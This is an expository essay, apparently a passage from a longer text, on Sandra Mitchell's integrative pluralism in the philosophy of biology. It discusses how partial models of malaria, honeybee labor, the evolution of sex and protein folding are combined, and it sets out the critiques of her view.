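# Integrative pluralism and the combination of partial models in biology

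## Partial models in biology and the question of how they fit together

Almost every model in biology covers some of the causes at work in a living system and omits the rest. Researchers in different disciplines therefore tend to build several models of the same cell, ecosystem or epidemic, for different purposes. Since the early 2000s, Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has developed a view called integrative pluralism. She holds that biology needs many such models and that scientists have to combine them case by case, without a general method. Her opponents include philosophers who expect a single theory to eventually replace these models, and others who see no need to combine them.

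### Three models of malaria

Mosquitoes spread the blood parasite that causes malaria. *Associations between the Plasmodium falciparum genome and sickle haemoglobin* (Hamilton, Forster and colleagues, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. Scientists have modeled the disease for more than a century, and three of their models have little in common except their subject.

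The oldest model covers only mosquitoes, with no parasites or sick people. Ronald Ross, who showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit the malaria parasite, wanted to fight the disease by destroying mosquito larvae in standing water, but a large trial of the method at Mian-Mir in British India failed. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) describes the model Ross offered in response in 1904. In this model, adult mosquitoes wander at random in and out of an area without breeding water. Because they keep drifting in from outside, their density falls gradually toward the center, and the center is free of them only if the cleared area is large enough. A trial on too small a scale could therefore fail even if the method was sound.

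Ross published a model of transmission in 1908 and a second version in 1911. Here people catch the parasite from mosquitoes and mosquitoes catch it from people, and the number of mosquitoes is simply an input. In the notation of Feng, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Coupling ecology and evolution*, let c be the number of mosquitoes per person, a the rate at which a mosquito bites people, φ the chance that a mosquito picks up the parasite when it bites an infected person, and θ the chance that an infected mosquito's bite infects someone. People recover at rate γ and mosquitoes die at rate δ. One infected person stays infected for a time 1/γ and in that time infects acφ/γ mosquitoes. Each of those lives for a time 1/δ and infects aθ/δ people. Multiplying the two gives the number of new human infections that one case produces in an otherwise uninfected population:

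R = a²θφc / (γδ)

If R is below 1, malaria dies out. Ross's main conclusion was that the disease cannot sustain itself below a critical number of mosquitoes per person, c = γδ/(a²θφ), so a campaign can succeed without killing every mosquito.

The third model belongs to population genetics. Everyone has two copies of the gene for beta-globin, a part of the hemoglobin in red blood cells. A person with one copy of the sickle variant (a carrier) has partial protection against malaria, while a person with two copies has sickle-cell anemia. Carvajal-Rodríguez (2023), in *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics*, works through the textbook case. Carriers are assigned a fitness of 1, where fitness means relative success in surviving and reproducing. People without the variant have a fitness of 0.85 in regions with much malaria, and people with two sickle copies have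 a fitness of 0 where there is no modern medical care. Let q be the share of all copies that are sickle copies. A normal copy pairs with another normal copy with probability 1 − q, which reduces fitness by 0.15. A sickle copy pairs with another sickle copy with probability q, which reduces fitness by 1. The variant stops spreading when the expected reductions are equal, 0.15(1 − q) = q, which gives q ≈ 0.13. The model does not include mosquitoes or infections, and represents malaria only through the 0.15 reduction in fitness.

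Which of these models a person needs depends on what they want to do. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?*, report Mitchell's example that someone who wants to rid a population of malaria may only have to drain the swamps, and for that the genetics of sickle cells is irrelevant. A model of mosquito numbers is enough to work out how large an area to drain. But a health service that cannot remove all the mosquitoes also needs the transmission model to work out how many it can leave. Forecasting how common sickle-cell anemia will be several generations after the draining requires the genetic model and some account of how much malaria remains.

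### Leaving out and assuming falsely

All three models are partial because each represents some causes or features of a system and leaves others out. Philosophers often call this omission abstraction. In idealization, by contrast, the modeler deliberately assumes something false to simplify the model. The transmission model involves both. It leaves out human genes entirely, which is an abstraction, and it spreads mosquito bites randomly and evenly over the population, which is an idealization because in any real village some people get bitten far more than others. Smith and colleagues list a dozen or so simplifying assumptions shared by models in Ross's tradition, including a single species of mosquito and a constant ratio of mosquitoes to people.

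Integration means using several partial models together to explain, predict or control one concrete case, while the models remain distinct. A ministry would be integrating models if it used the first malaria model to size its drainage works, the second to set its target and the third to plan its blood clinics. Unification means replacing several models with one theory or model that covers everything they did. The distinction is not always sharp. Feng and colleagues wrote a single system of equations for malaria transmission and the sickle gene, which looks like unification on a small scale, but their system leaves out people with two sickle copies, whom the textbook genetic model includes.

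### Compatible models, conflicting applications

A model that leaves something out cannot contradict a model of the thing it leaves out. The transmission model and the genetic model are therefore compatible, since each describes what would happen if nothing else interfered. Mitchell points out in *Why integrative pluralism?* that this compatibility ends when scientists apply such models to a concrete case, because the other causes are then present and do interfere.

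The transmission model leaves out the sickle variant, so applying it to a village where a fifth of the people are carriers falsely assumes that carriers and non-carriers are the same. Applying the genetic model there assumes that malaria will keep reducing non-carriers' fitness by 0.15 however common the gene becomes. There is some evidence against both assumptions. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, cite a study in which infected carriers of the sickle variant could pass the parasite to twice as many mosquitoes as infected non-carriers. If that holds generally, the spread of the sickle gene changes the amount of malaria, which in turn changes how much the gene benefits carriers. More transmission may mean more deaths, but even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because Gonçalves and colleagues also note that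 severe malaria can be less frequent where transmission is very intense, perhaps because infants there acquire immunity while their mothers' antibodies still protect them.

Feng and colleagues handled the interaction by using the fact that infections come and go over days and months, whereas gene frequencies shift over decades. They first held the share of carriers, w, fixed and solved for the level of infection. The threshold quantity becomes an average over the two kinds of people, R = R₁(1 − w) + R₂w, where R₁ is its value in a population of non-carriers and R₂ its value in a population of carriers. Then they let w change slowly and the level of infection adjust to it. Whether a rare sickle gene spreads depends on which group has the lower total death rate. The transmission side of the model determines how much malaria contributes to each rate, so the model calculates what the textbook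 fixes at 0.15.

The coupled model is still partial because it assumes a constant ratio of mosquitoes to people. Feng and colleagues defend this assumption for any given area over the past two or three centuries, but warn that the predictions may be very sensitive to it. A drainage campaign changes the ratio, so anyone using the coupled model after one would have to get the new ratio from another source, such as a model of mosquito numbers.

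Partial models can also conflict in a plainer way, over what explains a single observed number. In parts of Africa, about 24 percent of copies of the beta-globin gene carry the sickle mutation. *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency* (Habibzadeh, 2024) reports that a simulation with malaria and sickle-cell disease as the only forces gave around 14 percent, and suggests that malaria and the sickle gene may also protect people against other diseases. A malaria model and a model of some other disease are compatible as models of possible causes, but they compete as explanations of the 24 percent, because the more one cause accounts for, the less remains for the other.

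The size of the protection is also in question. *Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype* (Band, Leffler and colleagues, 2021) compared children with severe malaria in Gambia and Kenya with the general population. Against parasites that lacked three particular genetic variants, children with the sickle gene had about 1 percent of other children's risk of severe malaria. Against parasites with all three variants, they had 83 percent of other children's risk, and the data were consistent with no protection. The estimates rest on only 49 severe cases in children with the sickle gene, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Hamilton and colleagues have since found the link between the sickle gene and two of the three variants in patients with mild malaria in Ghana. A fixed disadvantage of 0.15 therefore averages over parasites that behave very differently, and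 the average may differ between countries.

Mistakes of this kind have practical consequences. An outbreak forecast, a decision that a chemical is hazardous, or a mathematical proof that some system is safe for people may rest on several biological models. Any error in how the models were combined then affects the conclusion, even if each model is good on its own.

### Four answers

Reductionists regard the variety of models as temporary, a view that Mitchell (2023) rejects in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*. As Mitchell presents their argument, there is one world, made entirely of matter, and if the descriptions that scientists accept are true of it, they cannot contradict one another. Since organisms consist of cells, cells of molecules and molecules of atoms, an account of the most basic parts and how they combine should yield all the rest. Mitchell quotes the standard definition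 of reduction, given by the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1961, under which one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's assumptions and from definitions that link the two vocabularies. The physicist Steven Weinberg hoped that explanations would converge in this way on a "final theory".

The argument is stronger with a further premise, causal completeness, which holds that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. The philosopher John Dupré illustrates it with an electron in the finger of someone typing the letter b. If earlier events among particles are enough to make the electron move, then the wish to type a b seems to play no causal role, and talk of wishes, genes or epidemics is at best a convenient shorthand. Dupré himself argues that because reduction repeatedly fails in biology and psychology, causal completeness must be false. Mitchell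 shares his dislike of reductionism but does not think this argument works. The failures show that nobody has carried out the reductions, and a reductionist claims only that they are possible in principle.

The more careful reductionists did not expect reducing biology to physics to be easy. In her review of Mitchell's 2003 book, *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, Plutynski doubts that anyone ever believed in simple derivations of biology from physics. She notes that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim were already calling for complex principles to bridge the sciences in 1956. Genetics has nevertheless remained a difficult case. *Integration in biology*, a survey article, gives the example of dominance, in which one copy of a gene masks the other, as a concept from classical genetics that molecular biology fails to account for.

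A second answer still seeks unity but doesn't insist on basing it in physics. Michael Friedman, in 1974, and Philip Kitcher, in 1981, argued that science explains by bringing more phenomena under one theoretical pattern. For Kitcher, science progresses by covering the widest range of phenomena with the fewest patterns of explanation. Newton did this for falling bodies and planets, and Darwin for finches, pigeons and orchids. The genetic model of sickle-cell resistance has some of this breadth, because its balance of disadvantages applies to any gene that benefits its carriers most in a single copy, whatever the reason. But the model achieves that breadth by reducing malaria to one number, and breadth is little help to someone who needs to know what that number will be in a particular district next year.

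The third answer is that the models do not need to be combined. It draws on a scheme that many biologists learn early. Ernst Mayr distinguished questions about how a trait works from questions about why it evolved, and Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behavior, expanded the two questions into four in 1963. Paul Sherman revived the scheme in 1988 as "levels of analysis". Biologists who ask why worker bees divide their labor may want to know when in evolution the habit arose, how it now benefits the colony, how it develops over a bee's life, or which hormones and signals trigger it. These are different questions, so their answers do not compete. Sherman wrote that "competition between alternatives appropriately occurs within and not among levels".

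The scheme has settled many disputes in which people were talking past each other. Isolationist pluralism goes further and concludes that people who work at different levels can ignore one another. Malaria is a counterexample. The question of why the sickle gene persists is about its benefits, and the question of how well carriers infect mosquitoes is about mechanism, but the answer to the second may change the answer to the first. *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations* (Shaw 2016) reconstructs a more general objection that Adrian Cussins raised in 1992. Explanations at different levels could be wholly independent only if nature had gaps between the levels, and it has none, since chairs consist of molecules and people consist of cells.

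The last answer, "anything goes", is associated with Paul Feyerabend, who reached it by studying the history of science. He found no foundational standard for ruling out a method or a form of argument, and concluded that scientists should rule out none. He meant this as advice for making progress, because he thought a science with many rival approaches moves faster than one that has settled on a method. Some sociologists of science defend a related position, that a claim has authority because a group of scientists accepts it. Feyerabend's view has some merit as advice to a research community about which ideas to fund, but it doesn't help someone who has two models that imply different things about the same village. Mitchell finds it equally unacceptable to keep every theory, consistent or not, and to insist that all of them reduce to one. She proposes integrative pluralism as a position between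 the two.

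## Mitchell's argument for integration without unification

Mitchell agrees with reductionists that there is a single world made of matter, but disagrees with them about how descriptions of it are related. In her 2023 restatement, she distinguishes physicalism, the claim that everything is physical, from what she calls "physics-ism", the claim that physics can in principle supply every description and explanation. She accepts physicalism but argues that it does not imply physics-ism.

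Her argument has five steps:

1. There is one world, and everything in it is physical.
2. Every scientific representation is partial.
3. Physicalism therefore gives no guarantee that descriptions in biology will translate into descriptions in physics.
4. Evolution has produced living systems whose causes differ from one lineage and one setting to another.
5. Scientists therefore have to integrate their models locally, and no general procedure will do the work for them.

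### Testing the steps

Mitchell treats the existence of one physical world as an assumption that underlies all science, and no experiment could test it on its own. The assumption still limits her pluralism, because it rules out accepting contradictory descriptions.

The claim that every representation is partial is mostly conceptual. A description that included every feature of a bee colony at every scale would amount to a second colony, and would be just as hard to understand. Mitchell compares it to a full-size map of a town, which would not help anyone find city hall. She thinks physics is as partial as biology. Different biological theories treat the same person as a host to parasites, a consumer in an ecosystem or a warm-blooded animal, and each picks out different features. A physicist who describes the person as a collection of particles also picks out only some features, and physical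 theory does not cover all the local circumstances that affect what the person does next.

It follows that translation between two partial descriptions may fail, but not that it always does. The coupled malaria equations of Feng and colleagues are partial, yet they recover part of the textbook genetic model. Whether a particular reduction is possible is therefore an empirical question. Mitchell agrees, and expects "moments of partial reductions" along with "islands of local unification".

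In 1999 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that reduction is possible at least in principle. He proposed to define a higher-level property by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads to groans and winces. Kim also assumed that every material object has a unique and complete description in terms of its smallest parts. On these assumptions, whatever plays the role of pain in someone's body also has such a description, and pain causes nothing beyond what the parts already cause.

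Mitchell rejects the assumption of a complete description, for the reason already given. She adds that Kim's definition hides how a higher-level state arises and persists. In a flock, each bird avoids collisions, lines up with its neighbors and stays close to them. These movements shape the flock, and its shape then affects how each bird moves and whether a predator catches it. Matching the flock to its birds at a single moment leaves out this loop. Kim could reply that he needs only the complete physical facts, whether or not anyone can write them down. But physics would then explain the flock in a sense that no physicist or anyone else could use. Mitchell's argument is strong against reductionism as a claim about the explanations scientists can give, but weaker against the claim that the physical facts settle everything.

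Mitchell's further argument, from structure, is weaker than her argument from partiality. What a complex object does depends on its material and on how the material is arranged. If "the physical level" means only the material, then the arrangement is an additional cause and the physical level is not causally complete. If it includes the arrangement, then large structured objects count as physical too, and the smallest parts lose their special status. Plutynski asks when anyone could be sure that no explanation in terms of smaller parts might replace a structural one. Her doubt seems justified, because physicists routinely describe where particles are and how they act on one another, and a reductionist who is allowed to use the arrangement of the parts needs nothing more.

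The step about evolution in Mitchell's argument is empirical. In her 2003 book, she distinguishes three ways in which living things are complex. They have many parts that are organized nonrandomly, they develop and behave in ways that feed back on themselves, and they have evolved different solutions to similar problems. For example, marsupials fill roles in Australia that placental mammals fill elsewhere. Chance contributed to this variety, as when a meteor ended the age of the dinosaurs.

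Because of their evolutionary history, biological generalizations hold only within limits. Philosophers have traditionally required a law of nature to be universal, free of exceptions and necessary. A mile-wide sphere of uranium-235 cannot exist because that much uranium would explode, whereas the absence of a mile-wide gold sphere is an accident. Mendel's rule that half of an organism's sex cells carry each copy of a gene falls between these cases. It is not an accident, but it has exceptions because some genes bias their own transmission, and the process behind it evolved. Mitchell counts such rules as "pragmatic laws" if they are stable enough to support predictions and explanations. Anyone who combines several of these laws has to check that each holds in the case at hand.

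Variation in biological causes is a matter of degree. Mitchell herself mentions Kleiber's law, under which an animal's metabolic rate rises with the 3/4 power of its body mass, and this law applies to a very wide range of species. Her final step, that no algorithm exists for integration, depends on the strength of the evidence about variation. That evidence makes it unwise to expect a useful general procedure but does not prove that one is impossible.

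### Honeybees and ants

Mitchell's main example is the division of labor in honeybee colonies. Young workers clean the nest and feed the brood, and older workers guard the entrance and forage. Some bees specialize and others do a bit of everything. When a colony's needs change, its workers switch jobs to meet them, although no bee is in charge.

Mitchell and the entomologist Robert Page built a model in 1991 in which this order arises from differences between bees. A bee starts a task when a stimulus, such as the smell of hungry larvae, exceeds its threshold, and its work then lowers the stimulus. Suppose that a colony has 100 workers with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The stimulus rises by 20 units an hour, and each working bee removes one unit an hour. The stimulus settles at 20, where the 20 bees with the lowest thresholds do all the work. If a predator eats those 20, the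 stimulus rises to 40 and the next 20 bees take over. But if all 100 bees had a threshold of 20, the colony would alternate between everyone working and nobody working.

Page and Mitchell simulated networks of 100 such bees with random thresholds. They compared bees that checked the stimulus all at once, one after another or in random order, and also ran versions with two tasks. In real colonies, thresholds plausibly differ because a honeybee queen mates with many males and her daughters inherit different genes. The model treats a worker's threshold as fixed for life, so it leaves out age and learning.

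Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published a learning model in 1987 in which all workers start out the same. Success at a task makes a worker more likely to try it again, and failure makes it less likely, so small early differences grow until the workers are specialists. The model does not include inherited differences. In 1992, Chris Tofts and Nigel Franks published a model without inheritance or learning. Its workers look for jobs close to where they are, and older workers drift outward as new ones hatch in the middle of the nest. All three are models of self-organization, in which order emerges from the workers' interactions without a plan or a leader. Other biologists have studied juvenile hormone, which affects when a bee moves from nursing to foraging.

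Like the malaria models, these are compatible until a biologist applies them to a concrete case. If bee number 47 in a particular hive is a forager, each model can attribute her job entirely to its own cause. A simple way to combine them is to let several causes set her threshold for foraging:

threshold = inherited level − effect of age − effect of experience

A biologist could raise bees from different fathers in the same hive, keep some of them from foraging early, and then estimate how much each cause contributes.

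Even this modest formula holds only if the three effects are additive, and they may not be. Mitchell points out that social conditions can change which genes are active in a honeybee. The "inherited level" would then depend on what the rest of the colony is doing, and the biologist would have to change the genetic model before combining it with the others. The separate models don't show whether this change is necessary, so biologists have to study honeybees to find out.

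Like honeybees, ants divide their labor, and their tasks shift with age, learning and circumstances. But most ant colonies have far less genetic diversity than honeybee colonies, so a model based on inherited differences often does not apply to them. Mitchell concludes that the explanation for ants will have different components. She notes an exception, a species of leaf-cutting ant in which Jacobus Boomsma and colleagues found nearly as much genetic diversity as in honeybees. Biologists therefore have to check the particular species rather than treat all ants alike.

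A defender of unification could fairly reply that the formula above would cover both insects if the inherited differences were set close to zero for most ants and higher for honeybees and Boomsma's species. Many ants might still differ in their thresholds because of age or experience. This would be the kind of single pattern with adjustable numbers that Kitcher values. The ant case shows that an integrated explanation for honeybees cannot be applied to ants unchanged, but it does not rule out a general model of thresholds. With such a model, most of the work would still be filling in the numbers and deciding whether the effects add up.

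Some biologists treat a colony as a single organism, and Mitchell is similarly wary of this comparison. In *Constitutive Complexity* (2003), a chapter of her book, she warns that it misleads people who overlook how differently organisms and colonies can be organized.

### Three kinds of integration

How scientists combine models depends on how the causes interact. Mitchell distinguishes three kinds of integration, the first of which uses mechanical rules such as vector addition. Two forces of 3 and 4 newtons pulling on an object at right angles give a total of √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons, regardless of how the forces arise. In biology, Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, similarly tried to add up the effects of mutation and selection.

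A textbook version of his calculation concerns a gene variant that kills anyone who has two copies. Let q be the variant's share of all copies of the gene. Selection lowers q by about q² per generation, and mutation raises it by a small amount μ. The two effects balance when q² = μ, so q = √μ. If one copy in 100,000 mutates per generation, the variant makes up about 0.3 percent of all copies. Adding the effects works because both are tiny in each generation and act on the same quantity over the same time.

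Mechanical rules fail where causes depend on one another. Mitchell's example is the slime mold, which lives as single cells while it has enough bacteria to eat. When food runs out, the cells signal each other and gather by the tens of thousands into a slug-like body. Some then form a stalk and others spores. A rule that adds up the behavior of isolated, well-fed cells would not predict that a stalk forms.

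For such cases Mitchell suggests local theoretical unification, in which scientists model several features of a process jointly. Examples include the coupled equations for malaria and the sickle gene, and a model that combines the effects of predators and food supply on an ecosystem. The approach resembles the unification that Friedman and Kitcher recommend, but Mitchell thinks the proper scope of such a model depends on its purpose and the system being modeled.

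The last kind, explanatory concrete integration, is for systems with so many partly independent causes that researchers cannot build even a local theory. Mitchell's examples include Lake Erie, with its invading mussels, pollution and fisheries, and major depression, which Deulofeu and Suárez discuss in detail. Researchers have linked depression to serotonin, hormones, changes in brain structure, family history and stress, but none of these is present in every patient. Mitchell drew on a 2005 study by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, in which depression was more likely to follow stressful events in people with certain variants of a serotonin gene. She took this as evidence that genetic and social causes must appear in the same explanation.

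Later evidence has undermined this example. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues looked for such effects in much larger samples, including hundreds of thousands of people, and found no support for them. Depression may well have causes at several levels, but an integrated explanation is no better than the findings it combines. A false finding can even gain credibility by linking two fields whose researchers hoped for a connection.

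Some patterns of integration recur. In 1977 the philosophers Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull described several ways that one field can connect with another. Researchers in one field may identify the physical location of something described in the other, or the cause of an effect observed there. William Bechtel added more patterns in 1986, and Mitchell thinks further case studies will extend the list. The list is not an algorithm, but it gives scientists who have to combine two models a place to start.

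Plutynski asks why integrative pluralism counts as pluralism, since one can favor local unifications without believing that all of science will be unified. She wonders whether it is more than "a very cautious endorsement of explanatory or theoretical unification". The question is fair for mechanical rules and local unification, which few unificationists would object to. The remaining disagreement is about scale. On this point, Mitchell and Dietrich (2006), in *Integration without Unification*, cite as evidence the evolutionary synthesis, which brought much of biology under a common theory of evolution in the first half of the 20th century. They argue that the study of molecular evolution later fragmented the synthesis, and that biologists can still integrate explanations without restoring it.

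### One true explanation per case

Mitchell writes that there is "only one 'true' integrated explanation for honeybees" and one for leaf-cutting ants. This has led to the objection that her view amounts to monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021, revised February 2026), Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters define monism as the view that science ultimately aims at a single, complete account of the world. If each case has one true explanation, all those explanations together would seem to make up such an account, though a very long one, and the partial models would only be tools for writing it.

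Critics also say that Mitchell's pluralism is too easy. A summary in *Pluralism Abstracts*, which cites Longino and the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, calls it "trivially perspectival" because it relies on models that complement one another. Photographs of the front and back of a house also differ, but combining them requires no philosophy of pluralism. Longino defends a stronger pluralism, arguing that different approaches to human behavior divide up the causes in ways that do not fit together. For example, a geneticist who studies aggression may divide the differences between people into genetic ones and all the rest, while a family researcher divides up "the rest" and leaves genes out. Longino does not expect anyone to combine their results into a single account.

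Whether Mitchell is a monist depends partly on the definition. In their edited collection *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Kellert, Longino and Waters describe the general idea of pluralism as the view that a single theory or approach cannot fully explain or investigate some phenomena. Mitchell agrees. An explanation of one honeybee colony that draws on four models is not a single theory, and it does not explain a nearby ant colony.

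But an integrated explanation is also a representation, so by Mitchell's own premise it must be partial, and it is hard to see how a partial representation could be the only true one. The best way to resolve this tension is to specify the question the explanation answers. For example, a beekeeper may ask why a colony is sending out too few foragers this spring, and an evolutionary biologist may ask why honeybee queens mate with so many males. Each question has a right answer about which causes mattered and how much. The answers must not contradict each other, but no one has to merge them. Mitchell allowed for this in 2023 by distinguishing how accurately a model fits the data from how adequately it serves a purpose. Shaw likewise concludes that integrative pluralism is committed to a form of pragmatism.

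On this reading, Mitchell's view survives but is more modest than the name "integrative pluralism" suggests. Integrated explanations vary because the questions they answer vary, and for a fully specified question Mitchell is as much a monist as anyone. Agnes Bolinska defends a modest monism about proteins that starts from a similar idea.

In *How pluralistic is pluralism really?* (2023), van der Merwe makes another accusation of hidden monism, this time about philosophy itself. He argues that Mitchell contradicts herself by presenting integrative pluralism as the correct understanding of science, because in 2020 she extended her pluralism to philosophy and accepted several equally legitimate understandings of science. He proposes treating pluralism as a short-term strategy on the way to a unified understanding, like the one physicists gained when James Clerk Maxwell merged electricity and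 magnetism. The inconsistency in Mitchell's philosophy does little to weaken her argument about biology. She could drop the 2020 extension and still hold that biologists need many models, since that claim is about models and is not itself one of them.

### What merging can lose

A stronger reason to keep models apart comes from the evolution of sex. A female who reproduces without males can have only daughters, who can all bear young, while a sexual female typically spends half her effort on sons. Other things being equal, the asexual line doubles its share in each generation. Something has to offset this twofold disadvantage of sex, and in a talk titled *Integration or Isolation?* the philosopher Carla Fehr counted more than 20 explanations of what it might be.

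Some of these explanations are about the environment. Parasites adapt to common types of host, and sex helps by producing offspring with unusual combinations of genes. Others are about harmful mutations. Sex concentrates many of these mutations in a few offspring, whose deaths remove the mutations from the population. Fehr (2006), in *Explanations of the evolution of sex*, argues that these accounts depend on local factors for their explanatory power and that no single framework can contain them all. They all describe mechanisms, but in her view they explain because they describe particular kinds of mechanism in particular contexts, so calling them all "mechanisms" unifies very little.

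If Fehr is right, merging these models would lose information. The parasite model shows how long sex can persist when parasites keep adapting and mutations do not matter, and the mutation model shows how high the mutation rate must be if there are no parasites. A merged model that fits one species of snail may give the right total advantage of sex without showing what either cause could do alone. A biologist who then studies a species with few parasites would need the separate mutation model. Integrative pluralists should therefore keep the separate models after integrating them. Mitchell's more recent work also supports this, since van der Merwe quotes her as saying that models can be "interactively integrated" while remaining plural.

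None of this shows that biologists should avoid combining explanations of sex. A review of *Scientific Pluralism*, the volume that includes Fehr's paper, found the paper's case study less detailed than most of the others. Biologists had already proposed combining environmental and mutation-based theories in *A pluralist approach to sex and recombination* (1999), because several mechanisms may be at work and may interact. Two decades later, *Why Sex?* found that surprisingly few papers had taken up the idea, probably because it is hard to test several mechanisms at once. The few that did so pointed to a potentially important interaction between parasites and harmful mutations, which no one could have found by studying either cause alone.

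Merging models also has a drawback that better data will not remove. Meirmans and Strand (2010), in *Why Are There So Many Theories for Sex*, trace disagreements about what makes a good theory of sex to a trade-off between generality, realism and precision. A combined model may be more realistic about one species, but it will usually apply to fewer species or make vaguer predictions, so which model is better depends on what the biologist wants to know.

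### When integration is not worth attempting

Deulofeu and Suárez generalize the doubt. They think integration is often a good strategy but deny that scientists should always aim for it, because it is sometimes undesirable and sometimes impossible.

Integration may be undesirable because scientists want different things from an explanation. In stem-cell research, for example, some biologists want molecular details that they can manipulate, and others want general mathematical principles. Each group regards the other's explanations as defective, so neither would accept a mixture. Integration may also add nothing useful. In Deulofeu and Suárez's example of bone fractures, a model at an intermediate scale answers the question, and finer detail would only hinder the explanation.

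Deulofeu and Suárez anticipate two replies from Mitchell. She can say that her view never required scientists to integrate where it serves no purpose, and her remark that draining swamps takes no genetics supports this. She can also appeal to mutual error correction, which she calls "joint refinement". When two methods or models disagree, researchers look for the biases of each and use one to correct the other, so an apparent incompatibility may turn out to be a fixable mistake. Deulofeu and Suárez accept that both replies are possible, but answer that both assume a community of researchers with the same aims and standards, which does not always exist.

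The exchange leaves Mitchell with a defensible but weaker position. If scientists should integrate models only when it helps answer their question, then no example of useful non-integration can count against her, and the advice is uninformative until someone explains when integration helps. Philosophers have also found cases where fields benefit from each other without integration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Till Grüne-Yanoff's work on evolutionary game theory, where disciplines had productive exchanges while keeping their concepts, methods and explanations separate.

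The more ambitious claim is that integration is sometimes impossible. Mitchell recognizes systems in which causes run from parts to wholes, and others in which they also run from wholes to parts. Deulofeu and Suárez propose that in some networks causes run only from the whole to the parts. Ecosystems, tornadoes and the World Wide Web can share the same mathematical structure although their parts have nothing in common. They argue that once a system has that structure, the structure governs its behavior and the nature of the parts makes no causal difference. A scientist would then have nothing to integrate at the lower level.

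But the existing parts can still have effects even if other parts could do the same job. An ecologist may be able to predict how a network responds to a disturbance without knowing which species occupy which positions, but the links in the network exist only because some of those species eat or pollinate others. The argument gives a good reason for leaving the parts out of some explanations, but not for thinking that they have no effects. Deulofeu and Suárez call this part of their paper schematic.

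### Starting from the problem

The philosopher Ingo Brigandt gives a more definite answer about when to integrate. Brigandt (2008), in *Beyond Reduction and Pluralism*, starts from scientific problems that no single field can solve, and his main case is the origin of evolutionary novelties. To explain how fins became limbs, for instance, biologists need fossils and family trees to establish which changes occurred and in what order, developmental biology to show how an embryo could build the new structure, and genetics to show how the change could be inherited. The problem determines which fields have to contribute and which is most fundamental, so Brigandt denies that the field that studies the smallest parts always has priority. Molecular genetics might well come first for a different problem about the same limb, such as why a particular mutation shortens the fingers.

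Brigandt develops the idea in *Explanation in biology*, where he describes how "problem agendas" coordinate interdisciplinary explanation. In *Integration in biology* he adds that a complex problem can motivate integration and provide a scaffold for the resulting explanation. A list of the questions that a full account of limbs must answer shows biologists what is missing and when they can stop adding models.

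Mitchell and Brigandt agree that integration is local and need not lead to a unified theory. Mitchell derives the need for integration mainly from the complexity of living things and the partiality of models, whereas Brigandt derives it from what biologists are trying to find out. Brigandt's approach handles the objections about purpose better. The two groups of stem-cell researchers fail to integrate their models because they work on different problems, and they need not do so until they share one. Brigandt's approach also makes sense of the idea that there is one right explanation per case, as long as the problem counts as part of the case.

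His account is less helpful when the problem has been defined but the models still disagree. Knowing that a question about limbs requires both fossils and genes does not tell a biologist what to do when the two imply different dates. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, philosophers still have much to do to work out what integration amounts to in practice and under what conditions it succeeds.

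## Protein structure and folding

Structural biologists trying to determine a protein's shape often get conflicting answers from two experiments. Joint refinement, a numerical procedure for combining the measurements, shows whether a single shape can fit both sets. Mitchell regards joint refinement as a clear case of integrative pluralism. Bolinska, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, argues that her own view, modest monism, describes protein science better.

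### Three models of folding

A protein is a chain of typically 50 to 2,000 amino acids that folds into a shape its function depends on. Bolinska (2022), in *A Monist Proposal*, cites a classic estimate of how hard it is to find that shape by trial and error. If each amino acid could take only three positions, a chain of 100 would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Yet in 1961 Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that proteins they had unfolded in a test tube refolded on their own, suggesting that the amino acid sequence is enough to determine the shape.

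Physicists explain this with free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of a shape with the number of ways the atoms can arrange themselves while keeping it. A protein keeps moving and spends most of its time in shapes with low free energy. The ratio of the time it spends in two shapes is e^(ΔG/kT), where ΔG is the difference in free energy and kT measures the energy of random thermal motion, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. A difference of 1 kilocalorie per mole makes one shape about five times as common as the other, and a difference of 3 about 150 times. The set of shapes a protein takes, with their probabilities, is its conformational ensemble.

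Mitchell compares three partial models of protein folding. The physical model describes the thermodynamics of the protein's possible shapes, with temperature and pressure as variables. It can show how heating the solution shifts the balance between folded and unfolded shapes. It idealizes water as uniform, but real water molecules bond to one another and form different arrangements around the oily and charged parts of the protein chain.

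The chemical model represents water more realistically. It can explain why oily amino acids end up in the protein's core, away from the water, and which replacements in the core are likely to disrupt the fold. But it leaves out every other molecule in the cell. The biological model adds these, including chaperones, which are proteins that help others fold correctly. Only this model can explain why a protein that folds well in a test tube misfolds in a cell with too few chaperones.

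The physical and chemical models conflict about water, and the chemical model is more accurate. The chemical and biological models do not conflict in this way, since the chemical model merely omits what the biological model includes. Bolinska points out that some chaperones form a closed chamber, called an Anfinsen cage, in which a protein can fold without disturbance. The biological model therefore explains why the chemical model's assumption of isolation is roughly true inside a crowded cell.

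However, the cell does not always restore test-tube conditions. Different three-letter codons can encode the same amino acid, and Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, note that the frequency of the codons in a gene can dramatically change how the protein folds. A model that starts from the finished amino acid chain cannot represent this effect, because the chain is the same whichever codons encode it.

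### What X-rays and NMR measure

In August 2019, X-ray crystallography accounted for 89 percent of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) for 8 percent (Schirò, Carlon and colleagues, 2020, *On the complementarity of X-ray and NMR data*). Neither method images the atoms directly.

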